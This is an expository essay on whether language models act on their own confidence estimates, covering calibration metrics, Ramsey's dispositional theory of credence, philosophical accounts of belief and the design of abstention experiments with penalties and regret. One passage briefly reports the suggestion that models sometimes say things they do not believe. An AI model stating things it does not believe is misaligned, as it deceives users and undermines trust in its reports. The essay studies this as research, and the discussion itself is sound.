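# Testing whether an AI system uses its own uncertainty

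## Credence, calibration and what it is to act on uncertainty

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes by repeatedly estimating which *token* (a word or a piece of one) should come next. If a user asks the model how sure it is of an answer, it will usually give a number, and researchers have other ways of extracting one. Many studies examine how accurate these numbers are, but far fewer examine whether they affect what the model does.

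Suppose two models both report 60% confidence that a certain treaty dates from 1648. Over many questions, Model A more often declines to answer, searches the web first, or asks the user for more detail when it reports 60% confidence than when it reports 95%. Model B answers immediately and in the same tone at both levels, without searching or asking. Someone who saw only the models' confidence reports could not tell them apart, even though B's reports could be deleted without changing anything else B does.

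Philosophers call a degree of belief in a proposition a *credence*, and by convention they measure it from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Schwarz, in *Are credences beliefs about probability?*, points out that a scale from 0 to 100 would serve just as well. The numbers represent how confident someone is in one proposition compared with another, which shows up in bets and other choices. Researchers who work on language models routinely attribute credences to them. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that these researchers mean this literally but may be wrong, either because the models have no credences or because the usual methods fail to detect them.

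### Calibration and discrimination

The standard way to grade a confidence number is to compare it with the truth. A number is *calibrated* if it matches the frequency of being right, so that answers held at 70% are right 70% of the time. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, write the condition as

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), where zero is a perfect score. To compute it, they sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

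*Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC can also compare any other two groups, such as the questions a model declined and those it answered.

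Confidence scores can be well calibrated without ranking right answers above wrong ones, or rank them correctly without being well calibrated. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) demonstrates this with two answers, one right and one wrong. If both get 50%, calibration is perfect, but AUROC is 0.5 because the scores don't separate them. If the right answer gets 99% and the wrong one gets 98%, the ranking is perfect, but the calibration is terrible.

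Models A and B can do well on both counts. Suppose a researcher asks each model 200 questions without letting it decline any, and the two produce the same record. The researcher then asks the same questions again and lets the models decline.

| Confidence | Questions | Right | Wrong | Model A, if free to decline | Model B, if free to decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 5 | answers | answers |
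| 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 | declines | answers |

Both models have a calibration error of exactly zero and the same AUROC, about 0.75. Of the 6,975 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, 3,800 have the right answer at 95% confidence and the wrong one at 60%, and another 2,875 are ties. Yet in the second round B gives 45 wrong answers and A gives 5, because B never acts on its confidence.

A's caution leads it to withhold 60 answers that would have been right. If the penalty for a wrong answer is no larger than the reward for a right one, answering all 200 is the better policy, and we would learn nothing from B's steadiness. The contrast between the models is informative only where 60% and 95% call for different actions, so the tests need a carefully designed payoff.

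### Where the number comes from

Researchers have four usual sources for the number. Keeling and Street illustrate three of them with the proposition that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

*Answer probability* is the probability the model gives the token "True" when a researcher asks it whether the statement is true or false. *Stated confidence*, which papers often call verbal or verbalized confidence, is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. *Sampling confidence* is the share of repeated answers that agree. For example, if 95 runs out of 100 name Fincher, it is 0.95. This share depends on the sampling settings, and Keeling and Street worry that a user who turns up the *temperature*, which makes less likely tokens come up more often, will lower the apparent confidence without changing the model itself.

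The remaining source is a *probe*, a small separate predictor that researchers train on the model's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) to estimate whether the model will answer correctly. Yang and colleagues estimate that running a probe takes less computation than producing a single token. Sampling, by contrast, requires producing many full answers. But a probe may extract information from the activations that the model never uses.

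A measure can also combine answer probability with stated confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes one that averages the digits the model might state as its confidence, weighted by the probability of each.

These methods don't reliably converge on a single quantity. Yang and colleagues tested several on three open models and found that the quality of stated confidence depended heavily on the model. For gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence was among the best methods. For Qwen3-8B, its mean squared error on a set of hard factual questions was 0.467, worse than the 0.311 that random numbers would have scored. Earlier comparisons had also contradicted one another about whether stated confidence beats the alternatives, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the best method can change with how one measures,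 even when the answers stay the same.

Confidence signals with similar calibration can differ in *resolution*, which is how much accuracy at each confidence level differs from the overall average. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a verbal, a behavioural and an internal signal and found statistically indistinguishable calibration errors of 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037. The behavioural signal, a consensus measure, had more than twice the resolution of the verbal one. The pooled errors come from somewhat different sets of questions for each signal, so the calibration comparison is only approximate. Anyone who asks whether a model uses "its confidence" therefore has to specify which signal they mean.

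Researchers also have to specify when they measured a model's credence, because many current systems are *reasoning models*, which write out a chain of thought before giving a final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and made up a justification. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checked them against the clues, and settled on the coffee bean.

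A reasoning model can know much more at the end of its reasoning than at the start. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore asks for the model's confidence twice: before reasoning, that it can solve the question at all, and afterwards, that its particular answer is correct. Reasoning also gives the model more ways to act on its uncertainty. An unsure model could think for longer or *backtrack*, meaning return to an earlier result and check or revise it.

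### Ramsey's traveller

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey set out the idea that a degree of belief must affect how a person acts. His essay *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, was published in 1931, after his death. He wanted to treat probability as a logic of partial belief, so he had to explain what it is to believe something to degree two-thirds.

Ramsey proposed that the degree of a belief is a causal property of it, roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". He thought it plainly false that the degree is the strength of a feeling of conviction, since the beliefs we hold most firmly often come with practically no feeling at all.

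The word "prepared" matters because Bertrand Russell had objected that many of our beliefs never lead to any action. Ramsey replied that arsenic is poisonous because it would kill anyone who ate it, even if nobody ever does. He said the same of his belief that the earth is round, which he rarely thought about but which would guide him whenever it became relevant. Philosophers call this kind of account *dispositional* because it treats having a belief as being disposed to act, choose and reason in certain ways.

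Ramsey's best illustration is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks one road is probably right and sees someone half a mile off across the fields. Is it worth walking over to ask? The surer the traveller is, the shorter the detour he will accept, so the longest acceptable detour measures his confidence. Let arriving at the right place be worth $r$ and at the wrong place $w$, and let a detour of distance $d$ cost $f(d)$. If he just follows his hunch, which is right with probability $p$, he can expect $pr + (1-p)w$. If he asks (and the stranger knows the way), he gets $r - f(d)$. At the longest detour he would accept, the two are equal, and so

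$$p = 1 - \frac{f(d)}{r - w}.$$

If $r$ is 10 and $w$ is 0, a traveller who is 60% sure should accept a detour costing up to 4, and one who is 95% sure should refuse any detour costing more than 0.5. Model B lacks this eightfold difference. It reports being 60% sure in one place and 95% sure in another, but will go no further out of its way in the first case than in the second.

The formula also shows that B may not be at fault. If the traveller does not care where he ends up, $r$ equals $w$, the fraction is undefined, and we cannot infer what he believes from his refusal to ask. Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, reads Ramsey as an early functionalist, someone who identifies a mental state by its causes and effects, and stresses that on this reading degrees of belief produce behaviour only together with desires. If an experimenter finds no difference in behaviour between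 60% and 95%, the model may not be using the number, or the task may have given it no reason to avoid mistakes.

Ramsey himself considered betting an imperfect measure of belief. He noted that offering someone a bet can change their opinion, and he thought it only approximately true that people do what they expect will get them what they want. He was also willing to attribute beliefs to very simple minds on the basis of their behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Frank Ramsey* quotes his remark that a chicken might count as believing a kind of caterpillar poisonous merely because, after unpleasant experiences, it abstains from eating them. Other philosophers doubt that behaviour is enough to establish belief, but experimenters can still use the proposal to decide what to look for.

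### Why good scores leave the question open

Calibration error and AUROC are calculated only from the model's confidence on each question and whether its answer was right. Neither measures what the model did with its confidence, so neither can distinguish A from B.

Calibration can improve without any change to the model. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) apply a common correction called temperature scaling before their main analysis. They divide the model's raw output scores by a constant and convert the results into probabilities, choosing the constant that minimizes calibration error on 1,000 separate questions. They do this after the model has answered, and it doesn't change which option the model prefers. Starting from the corrected probabilities, they then ask whether the model uses its confidence to decide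 when to answer.

A model might also be calibrated only because it copies calibrated people. Keeling and Street cite this warning from Stephanie Lin and colleagues, who developed early methods for stated confidence. The model's training text contains many examples of careful people writing "about 60%" after certain kinds of question, so it could learn when to use such phrases without their reflecting any assessment of its own answer.

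A confidence estimator can discriminate well between right and wrong answers without considering the answers at all. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulates an estimator that uses only the difficulty of each question. It achieves perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.83. The exact value is five-sixths if difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The estimator scores well because easy questions get more right answers, but it would assign the same confidence to a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

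Real models sometimes come close to Model B. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers step by step. Average stated confidence stayed nearly flat, as it should, since the penalty does not change how likely an answer is to be true. On the easier tests, models such as the GPT-5 series were also well calibrated. They still failed to abstain when their confidence and the penalty together made abstaining the better choice.

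Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, found a gap in the opposite direction, where models' behaviour changed but their stated confidence barely changed. Twelve models were asked questions that nobody could answer in advance, such as whether an asset's price would rise, and could make a call, search the web or decline. They made a call 6.5% of the time when given only the question, and 54% of the time when also shown a professional-looking panel of market indicators. Responses varied widely between models, and four of the twelve never made a call with any panel. For the others, an auditor who looked only at the stated probabilities would have seen almost no sign that the panel had changed anything.

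## Choosing what a number must do to count as the model's own credence

Model B reports 60% confidence on some questions and 95% on others, but treats them all alike. Philosophers could agree on every fact about B and still disagree about whether the 60% is a credence, because they disagree about what a credence is. Some take an agent's credences to be whatever degrees of belief make the best sense of its choices. Others take them to be internal states that help produce those choices. One proposal for language models considers only how likely the model is to say yes.

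### Credences as the best account of choices

Many economists treat credences as a way of summarizing choices. On this *behaviourist* view, as Keeling and Street describe it, an agent whose preferences are consistent enough behaves as if maximizing expected utility (the average value of outcomes, weighted by their probability). Its credences are the probabilities in that calculation, and nothing inside the agent needs to correspond to them.

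A behaviourist would give B's reports no special authority. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses four, and declining scores zero. Answering then has a higher expected score than declining only if the chance of being right is above 80%. If B acts to earn points and answers every question, its choices fit a credence above 80% on every one, whatever number it writes down.

*Interpretationists* such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it makes good sense of its behaviour, including its speech. B's words suggest a credence of 60% and its other actions suggest one above 80%, so an interpretationist has to ask which credence explains more of what B does.

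Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that the dispositional account is closely related. In Robert Stalnaker's version, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires, whatever they are, if it and your other beliefs were true. A belief should therefore serve any goal the agent has, so a number that affects only one kind of action falls well short. Eric Schwitzgebel also counts dispositions to think and to have conscious experiences, and he treats a being with only some of the usual dispositions as a borderline believer. B is disposed to report 60% but not to act on it, so it would be a borderline case at best.

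It is also unclear whether language models have dispositions stable enough for any of these accounts. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, judge the evidence inconclusive. The strongest evidence for stable dispositions comes from coding agents, which are language models that write and run software over many steps. They break a goal into parts, test their work and change the plan when it fails, and we naturally describe them as believing things about the code and wanting to meet the user's specification. The evidence against is that the goals come from the user's prompt, sessions typically start without memory of earlier ones, and a small change of wording can change what the model does.

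Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. One reply they discuss is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. If so, an experimenter who measures confidence in one conversation and abstention in another has measured two different agents. They also suggest that a steady goal, such as pleasing the user, underlies the variation, and that models sometimes say things they do not believe.

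### Credences as internal states with a role

For functionalists, a credence is an internal state that combines with desires to produce choices. Keeling and Street think researchers who attribute credences to models have something like this in mind. Behaviourists would offer consistent patterns of choice as evidence, but these researchers mostly offer confidence reports and repeated answers.

Keeling and Street do not think the current evidence settles whether such states exist. A model's own reports are weak evidence, since they may be mere imitation. Its abilities are suggestive but ambiguous evidence. For example, a model that navigates a simulated environment by text commands and then describes the layout might have degrees of confidence about where things are, or it might have picked up patterns in language that are good enough for the task. Probes can predict from a model's activations,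 better than chance, whether a statement is true. But they would also succeed if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth, and even if the model records statements as true or false in a belief-like way, it need not represent degrees of confidence in them.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser extent.

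*Accuracy* requires the representation to be right reasonably often on questions we would expect the model to know the answer to. *Coherence* requires it to respect logic and probability, so that confidence in a statement and in its negation add up to about 1. Rephrasing the statement should also leave the confidence unchanged. *Uniformity* requires one method of reading the representation to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. *Use* requires the model to rely on the representation, as one relies on a belief, when it determines what to write.

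None of these is enough alone. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that separated true statements from false ones with high accuracy, but when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence isn't enough to identify belief either, because other properties, such as "most Westerners believe this", can also be roughly coherent. A probe could also find a signal that is accurate, coherent and uniform but doesn't affect what the model does next.

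Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing for use by changing the representation and watching the output. In one of their imagined cases, a user who is going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. An experimenter then shifts the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and the model recommends the newspaper. In another, the user wants the cheaper of two record players, priced at $50 and $75. After a similar change to the activation for "75 is bigger than 50", the model recommends the $75 one as the cheaper.

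Both cases are stricter tests than asking the model whether the altered sentence is true. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark ran the simpler kind of test when they changed activations that seemed to encode truth and checked whether the model's answer moved between "True" and "False". A positive result there shows that the representation affects what the model says about the statement, and a positive result in the umbrella case would show that it also affects advice that depends on the statement. The corresponding test for a credence is to raise an internal confidence signal from low to high and see whether the model declines less often. If only the reported percentage rose, the model would be like Model B. Several experiments have now done something similar to this test.

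Use is still hard to establish, because we do not know how a model combines its beliefs with everything else. If an experimenter changes the representation of a grammatical subject from plural to singular, the verb should change from "are" to "is", which is easy to check. Changing a belief often gives no such definite prediction. More accurate beliefs would help both a model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive, but the two would write quite different things.

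Sometimes programmers decide what role stored information plays in a system. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe simulated characters built by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. The program stores each character's observations and goals in a text file, retrieves relevant sentences, and passes them to a language model, which plans the character's day. One character, whose file included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited the simulated town's residents. The sentences in the file have a belief-like or desire-like role because the planning step uses them. A stored confidence score that no step uses would have no such role, however accurate it was.

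### Credences as the probability of saying yes

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask for much less. Their Minimal Assent Connection starts from the question "Is it the case that $p$?" and adds up the probabilities of all the ways the model might assent, such as "yes", "sure" and "indeed". Call the total $as(p)$, and let $ds(p)$ be the total for dissent. The model's credence in $p$ is

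$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}.$$

If assenting replies have a total probability of 0.54, dissenting replies 0.06 and evasive replies 0.40, the credence is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06), or 0.9.

The definition presupposes that the model has beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think that a model trained only to continue text probably has none, because its internal states do not have the function of being true. They think later training for truthfulness can give the states that function. But they do not require the credence to affect any further action. By this definition, if Model B's probabilities of assent and dissent give 0.6, B has a credence of 0.6, even if it never declines, searches or hedges.

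Keeling and Street reject the same ratio. It leaves out replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the question, and they see no obvious way of combining a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". The ratio can also change with the wording of the question. Hofweber and colleagues leave out hedged replies so that they can test separately whether a model's hedges match its credence. That is sensible for a behavioural test, because if hedges helped to define the credence, a finding that the model hedges more at low credence would be partly true by construction.

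Their account is also limited to what they call revealed belief, so it fails for a model that can lie. They say that a stronger belief is harder to give up when there is evidence against it, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. A researcher would have to check whether a model at 0.95 resists contrary evidence more than a model at 0.6.

### Separating credence from preference

Accounts based on choices have a different problem, because very different credences can produce the same choice. Suppose a model declines a question, and its utility is 1 for a right answer and 0 for declining. It may be 60% sure of its answer, with a utility of −4 for a wrong one, or 90% sure, with a utility of −19 for a wrong one. In both cases answering has an expected utility of −1, so declining is the better choice.

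Ramsey's traveller raises the same difficulty. We could work out how sure he was of his road only because we assumed we knew how much he disliked the walk across the fields. Ramsey saw that he had to measure desires first, without assuming anything about how confident the person was. According to *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, he first finds a proposition that the person considers as likely true as false, then uses it to measure desires, and then derives the person's other credences from those desires.

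The proposition has to be one that the person does not care about for its own sake, which Ramsey called *ethically neutral*. Take a coin landing heads. Offer the traveller two gambles. In one, heads brings him to the right place (worth $r$) and tails to the wrong place (worth $w$), and in the other the results are swapped. If his credence in heads is $b$ and he is indifferent between the gambles, then

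$$br + (1-b)w = bw + (1-b)r,$$

which simplifies to $(2b-1)(r-w) = 0$. He does care where he ends up, so $r$ and $w$ differ, and $b$ must be one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* give the derivation in general form.

We can now use the coin to measure how much the traveller minds a detour. First, we find a detour such that he would be just as happy to reach the right place after it as to toss the coin between the right place and the wrong one. This detour lowers the value of his arrival by half of $r - w$. Next, we find a shorter detour such that he would be just as happy to take it as to toss the coin between reaching the right place with no detour and reaching it after the first one. The shorter detour lowers the value by a quarter of $r - w$. If it is also the longest detour he would accept to check his hunch, he is 75% sure of his road. We get this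 figure entirely from his choices, without guessing how much he minds walking.

The method works only if the traveller maximizes expected utility. Ramsey first presented this assumption in 1926 as a rough law of psychology. In *Probability and Partial Belief* (1929), he reinterpreted subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that we act this way. People often violate the theory, and language models may too.

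It is also harder to give a model a reason to report its real credence. With people, an experimenter can pay one dollar minus the square of the forecasting error, and someone who wants to make as much money as possible on average will do best by reporting their real credence. Herrmann and Levinstein object that a model cannot receive the money and might not care about it if it could. An experimenter can instead write a scoring rule into the prompt and tell the model to maximize its score, but then needs evidence that the model has adopted this goal. One check is to tell the model the chance of being right and see whether it chooses the action with the higher expected score. If it does, but still ignores its own 60% credence, a lack of interest in the score is no longer a good explanation.

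### The monk and the smoker

In 2007 the philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek objected to every account that ties credence to preference. They imagined a Zen monk who is confident that Mount Everest stands across the valley and that K2 does not, but who is indifferent among all things, so he has credences but no preferences. If such a monk is even conceivable, they argued, credences cannot consist in preferences. They concluded that philosophers should treat "degree of belief" as a basic concept.

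Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, accepts part of this. Two monks, Zee and Zed, want nothing, so they could have different credences but exactly the same preferences. New evidence would not help tell them apart, because they would still want nothing. So an agent's actual preferences do not always settle its credences. But Elliott thinks credences are still connected to preferences if we also consider what Zee and Zed would prefer if their desires changed and their beliefs stayed the same.

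Elliott illustrates this with a robot that has one compartment for beliefs and another for desires. An engineer holds the belief compartment fixed, puts the desire compartment into each of its possible states, and records what the robot would choose. Two different sets of credences may lead to the same choices under one set of desires, but he argues that, given a theory like expected utility, they are unlikely to do so under every set.

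Experimenters can do something similar with Model B by keeping the questions fixed and raising the penalty for mistakes. If B begins to decline the 60% questions while still answering the 95% ones, its credence had no effect earlier because B, like the monk, had no reason to act on it. If B accepts the goal and still answers everything at any penalty, the comparison with the monk fails, because his beliefs would guide him as soon as he began to care.

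Weakness of will, or acting against one's better judgement, is harder for a dispositional account to explain. A smoker may believe cigarettes will probably shorten her life, want a long life, and light another one anyway. We would not conclude she lacks the belief. Elliott discusses two ideas of David Lewis's that help here, though neither is specifically about weakness of will. The first is that our everyday theory of decisions allows for predictable irrationality when people are drunk, tired or under stress. The second is that what a state represents may depend on its role in typical members of a kind, so an unusual individual can have a belief that does not guide her in the normal way.

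The smoker's belief probably still affects other behaviour, such as telling her children not to start. Similarly, a model whose training rewarded it for always giving an answer might answer at 60% confidence but still hedge, or search when it has a search tool. One failure to abstain is therefore weak evidence that it has no credence. But Lewis's defence requires some typical case in which the state guides behaviour, so it doesn't cover a number that guides nothing in any setting.

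### Three verdicts on an unused number

We could say that B's number is not a credence. If the number still had no effect after experimenters changed the stakes, the wording and the available actions, most dispositionalists would agree, and Herrmann and Levinstein would at least consider it much less belief-like. The 60% would then be a forecast about B's answers that happens to come from B. It could still help a person decide whether to trust those answers.

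B could also have a credence that is idle. Hofweber and colleagues' definition and Eriksson and Hájek's view both allow this. But this verdict needs some positive evidence, or any accurate number a model prints would count as its credence. For example, the number might obey the rules of probability or change sensibly with new evidence. It might also affect the model's reasoning but not its actions, perhaps by limiting how confident the model becomes in conclusions that depend on it.

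Or B may have a credence that it uses only in some contexts. The number might affect whether B declines trivia questions but not whether it searches the web. The number would then only partly meet Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition. Someone who thinks each conversation produces a separate agent could instead say that some of these agents have the credence and others do not.

A single test in which the number has no effect is compatible with all three verdicts. Only further tests, with different stakes and actions, could tell them apart.

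### A graded criterion

The tests therefore need a criterion that a signal can meet to different degrees. The criterion has four parts, and each counts against a different reason the signal might look like the model's own credence without being it.

| Condition | What an experimenter should find | Explanation it makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to confidence | The model declines more often at 60% than at 95%, where the payoffs favour doing so | The number is only a report |
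| Responds to stakes | At the same confidence, the model declines more often as mistakes become costlier | The model has a fixed habit of declining certain questions |
| Does so across behaviours | The same signal also predicts searching, asking and hedging | The model learned one special routine |
| Does so causally | Changing the signal changes the behaviour | Something else, such as the difficulty of the question, drives both |

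The stakes condition comes from Elliott's proposal to vary desires while holding beliefs fixed. It also requires the confidence to stay the same as the penalty rises. The condition about several behaviours reflects Stalnaker's idea that a belief serves whatever desires an agent has. It also keeps a weak-willed model from failing because of one bad habit. The causal condition is Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of use.

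A signal can meet any combination of these conditions. If altering a signal changes whether the model abstains but not whether it searches, the signal has a real but narrow causal role. A signal may also predict every behaviour without influencing any of them, if hard questions both lower the signal and separately make the model cautious. Accuracy and coherence still matter. Some evidence suggests that stated confidence mixes an estimate of truth with a readiness to commit to an answer, and a signal of readiness alone could guide much of the model's behaviour without being a degree of belief that the answer is true.

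## Measuring confidence and setting up the decision

To find out whether a model's decisions respond to its confidence, an experimenter has to measure the two separately. Usually, the experimenter first asks each question without mentioning any later choice and records the model's confidence. The experimenter then asks the same question in a new conversation and offers the choice, for example by adding "decline" as an option. If the recorded confidence predicts the choice, this cannot be because the choice influenced the confidence.

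### Why confidence comes first

Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence with and without the option to decline, and got very different results. They first gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers and no way to decline, and recorded the calibrated probability of the answer it chose. Later they told it to decline by picking a fifth option whenever its confidence fell below a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. Under this instruction, they measured confidence as the highest probability among the four real answers.

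If confidence is an input to the decision, declining should depend on both the confidence and the threshold. A model that is 60% sure should answer when the threshold is 50% and decline when it is 70%. Kumaran and colleagues sorted the trials by confidence and threshold and compared how strongly declining was correlated with each ($r_C$ and $r_T$), using what they call a bandness index:

$$\text{bandness} = \frac{|r_C| - |r_T|}{|r_C| + |r_T|}.$$

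An index near 0 means that confidence and the threshold matter about equally, while one near 1 means that declining follows confidence and has little to do with the threshold. When confidence was measured beforehand, declining had a correlation of −0.69 with confidence and 0.63 with the threshold, giving an index of 0.042. When confidence was measured alongside the instruction, the correlations were −0.91 and 0.11, and the index was 0.78.

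The −0.91 is worse evidence that confidence drives declining, even though it may look better, because the decision has already affected the later measurement. This effect is partly arithmetic. When probability moves to the fifth option, less is left for the four answers, so a model that is about to decline will appear unconfident whatever its reason for declining.

Stated confidence can be contaminated too. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, the models are told the penalty, and they decide and state their confidence in the same reply. The flat average confidence mentioned earlier is reassuring, but a model could still adjust its stated confidence on each question to fit the decision it had just made. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, avoid this by asking for beliefs and actions in separate conversations. They note that asking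 people for a belief can affect their later actions. A model doesn't have this problem in a new conversation because it has no memory of having been asked.

The disadvantage of separate runs is that the model may not be in the same state in both. When GPT-4o was given the option to decline, its first choice was still its top-ranked real answer in 82% of trials. Kumaran and colleagues found that the top-ranked answer changed more often when a model declined. For Qwen 80B, it stayed the same in 90% of the trials the model answered and 77% of those it declined. The confidence measured in the first run is therefore less reliable on questions the model declines, which probably makes the link between confidence and declining look weaker than it is.

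Reasoning makes this problem worse. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about the same case five separate times and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers on a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A probability stated after one chain of reasoning can therefore misrepresent the belief behind a decision made after another. An experimenter can avoid this by letting the model reason once, copying the conversation, and asking for its confidence in one copy while offering the choice in the other.

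Smolin and Wilder also tested whether one stated probability is enough to measure a model's confidence. They gave each model 16 differently worded requests for probabilities and decisions, on topics such as kidney disease screening, and inferred the degree of belief that best explained its replies. For the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive power. It was a much poorer substitute in weaker models, whose decisions were also less consistent.

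### Choosing the penalty

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses $L$, and declining scores 0. If the model's confidence is $c$, the expected score from answering is

$$c - (1-c)L = c(1+L) - L.$$

This is at least zero, and answering is at least as good as declining, when

$$c \geq \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

This is the *decision threshold*. With $L = 4$ it is 0.8, as in the earlier example. A model with confidence 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 if it answers, half a point lower than if it declines.

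The experimenter can also use the formula to choose useful penalties. Models A and B reported confidence levels of 60% and 95%. These levels justify different actions only if the threshold falls between them, which requires a penalty between 1.5 and 19. Outside that range, a model should take the same action at both levels. In a test with four options, the option the model considers most likely always has a probability of at least 25%, so declining is never worthwhile when the penalty is below one-third.

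The experimenter also has to decide whether to correct the confidence for miscalibration. Suppose a model says 90% on questions that it gets right 70% of the time, and the penalty is 4. It should answer according to its reported confidence, but decline according to the corrected figure. Using the reported confidence tests whether the model acts on what it reports, while using the corrected confidence tests whether its decisions are good. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* uses uncorrected reports. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) corrects them using separate questions. It then holds each corrected confidence fixed while varying the terms on which a model can consult an expert, across 54 combinations of accuracy and cost.

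### Scoring the decisions

*Policy consistency* is the share of decisions that follow the threshold rule, given the model's own confidence. Suppose Models A and B make the same decisions as before whatever the penalty, so A declines all 100 of the 60% questions and B declines nothing. With a penalty of 4, A follows the rule on all 200 questions and B on only 100. With a penalty of 1, B follows it on all 200 and A on only 100, although B's decisions still don't depend on its confidence. High policy consistency at one penalty therefore shows that the decisions fit the confidence, but the fit may be a coincidence.

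*Regret* is the expected score lost by not taking the best action. It is zero when the model follows the rule, and otherwise

$$\text{regret} = (1+L)\left|c - \frac{L}{1+L}\right|.$$

In the worked case this gives 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Unlike policy consistency, regret is smaller for a narrow miss than for a large one. Dividing regret by $1+L$ gives *normalized regret*, the distance between the confidence and the threshold, which makes different penalties easier to compare.

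But regret is calculated as if the model's stated confidence were accurate, so overconfidence can hide bad decisions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* compared ten models on a very hard set of questions with penalties of 10 or more. Qwen3-Next-Think had the lowest normalized regret, 0.025, with an average stated confidence of about 94%. GPT-5-nano had a normalized regret of 0.368 with an average stated confidence of about 51%, although it scored slightly better than Qwen. Qwen's regret was low mostly because its confidence was inflated.

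Policy consistency and regret also assume that the model is trying to maximize the stated score. Yamin and colleagues propose two tests that don't require the experimenter to know the model's goal. The first checks whether the model's choices become steadily more suited to an outcome as its reported probability of that outcome rises. The second checks whether the report contains everything the model's choices reveal about the outcome. Suppose a model gives every patient in a group a 30% chance of a disease, but the patients it chooses to treat have the disease more often than the rest. Its choices must then draw on information that its reports leave out. Yamin and colleagues found that reports did leave out such information in diagnostic tasks from four medical settings, though only a little in the strongest models. Passing the second test alone proves little, since a model that reported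 and acted at random would also pass it.

The *logistic slope* measures how sharply behaviour changes with confidence. The experimenter fits

$$P(\text{decline}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_C c)}}$$

and looks at $\beta_C$, which should be negative. If it is −10 and the model is equally likely to answer or decline at 80% confidence, the model declines about 88% of the time at 60% and 18% of the time at 95%. Model B would have a slope of zero. Since the slope doesn't depend on where the model switches from answering to declining, it can detect a model that uses its confidence but is far too cautious. The switching point, $-\beta_0/\beta_C$, can then be compared with the correct threshold.

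A slope does not show that confidence causes a model to decline to answer, because question difficulty could affect both. Kumaran and colleagues therefore add difficulty and other features to the equation and check whether confidence still predicts declining. This controls only for the features they measured. Slopes are also hard to compare between models whose confidence numbers are spread differently.

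*Rank correlation* compares two orderings. It is 1 if the more confident cases always have more of some behaviour, −1 if they always have less, and around 0 if there is no consistent trend. It suits behaviour that comes in degrees, such as the number of searches a model makes, and doesn't assume a particular curve. Smolin and Wilder use a related measure, the concordance index, which extends AUROC to outcomes with more than two values. Neither measure shows how large the effect is. If a model declines 4%, 3%, 2%, 1% and 0% of questions in five rising bands of confidence, the rank correlation across the bands is −1, even though the model rarely declines in any of them.

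### Set-ups that cannot give an answer

Sometimes a model's confidence varies too little to test whether the model uses it. If its stated confidence is always 100%, the rule is to answer at any penalty, so the model gets perfect policy consistency and zero regret by always answering. In one task used by You and colleagues, Gemma-4-E4B-it had the same calibrated confidence, 0.516, on every question, so there was no slope to estimate. Harder questions or another way of measuring confidence might produce some variation.

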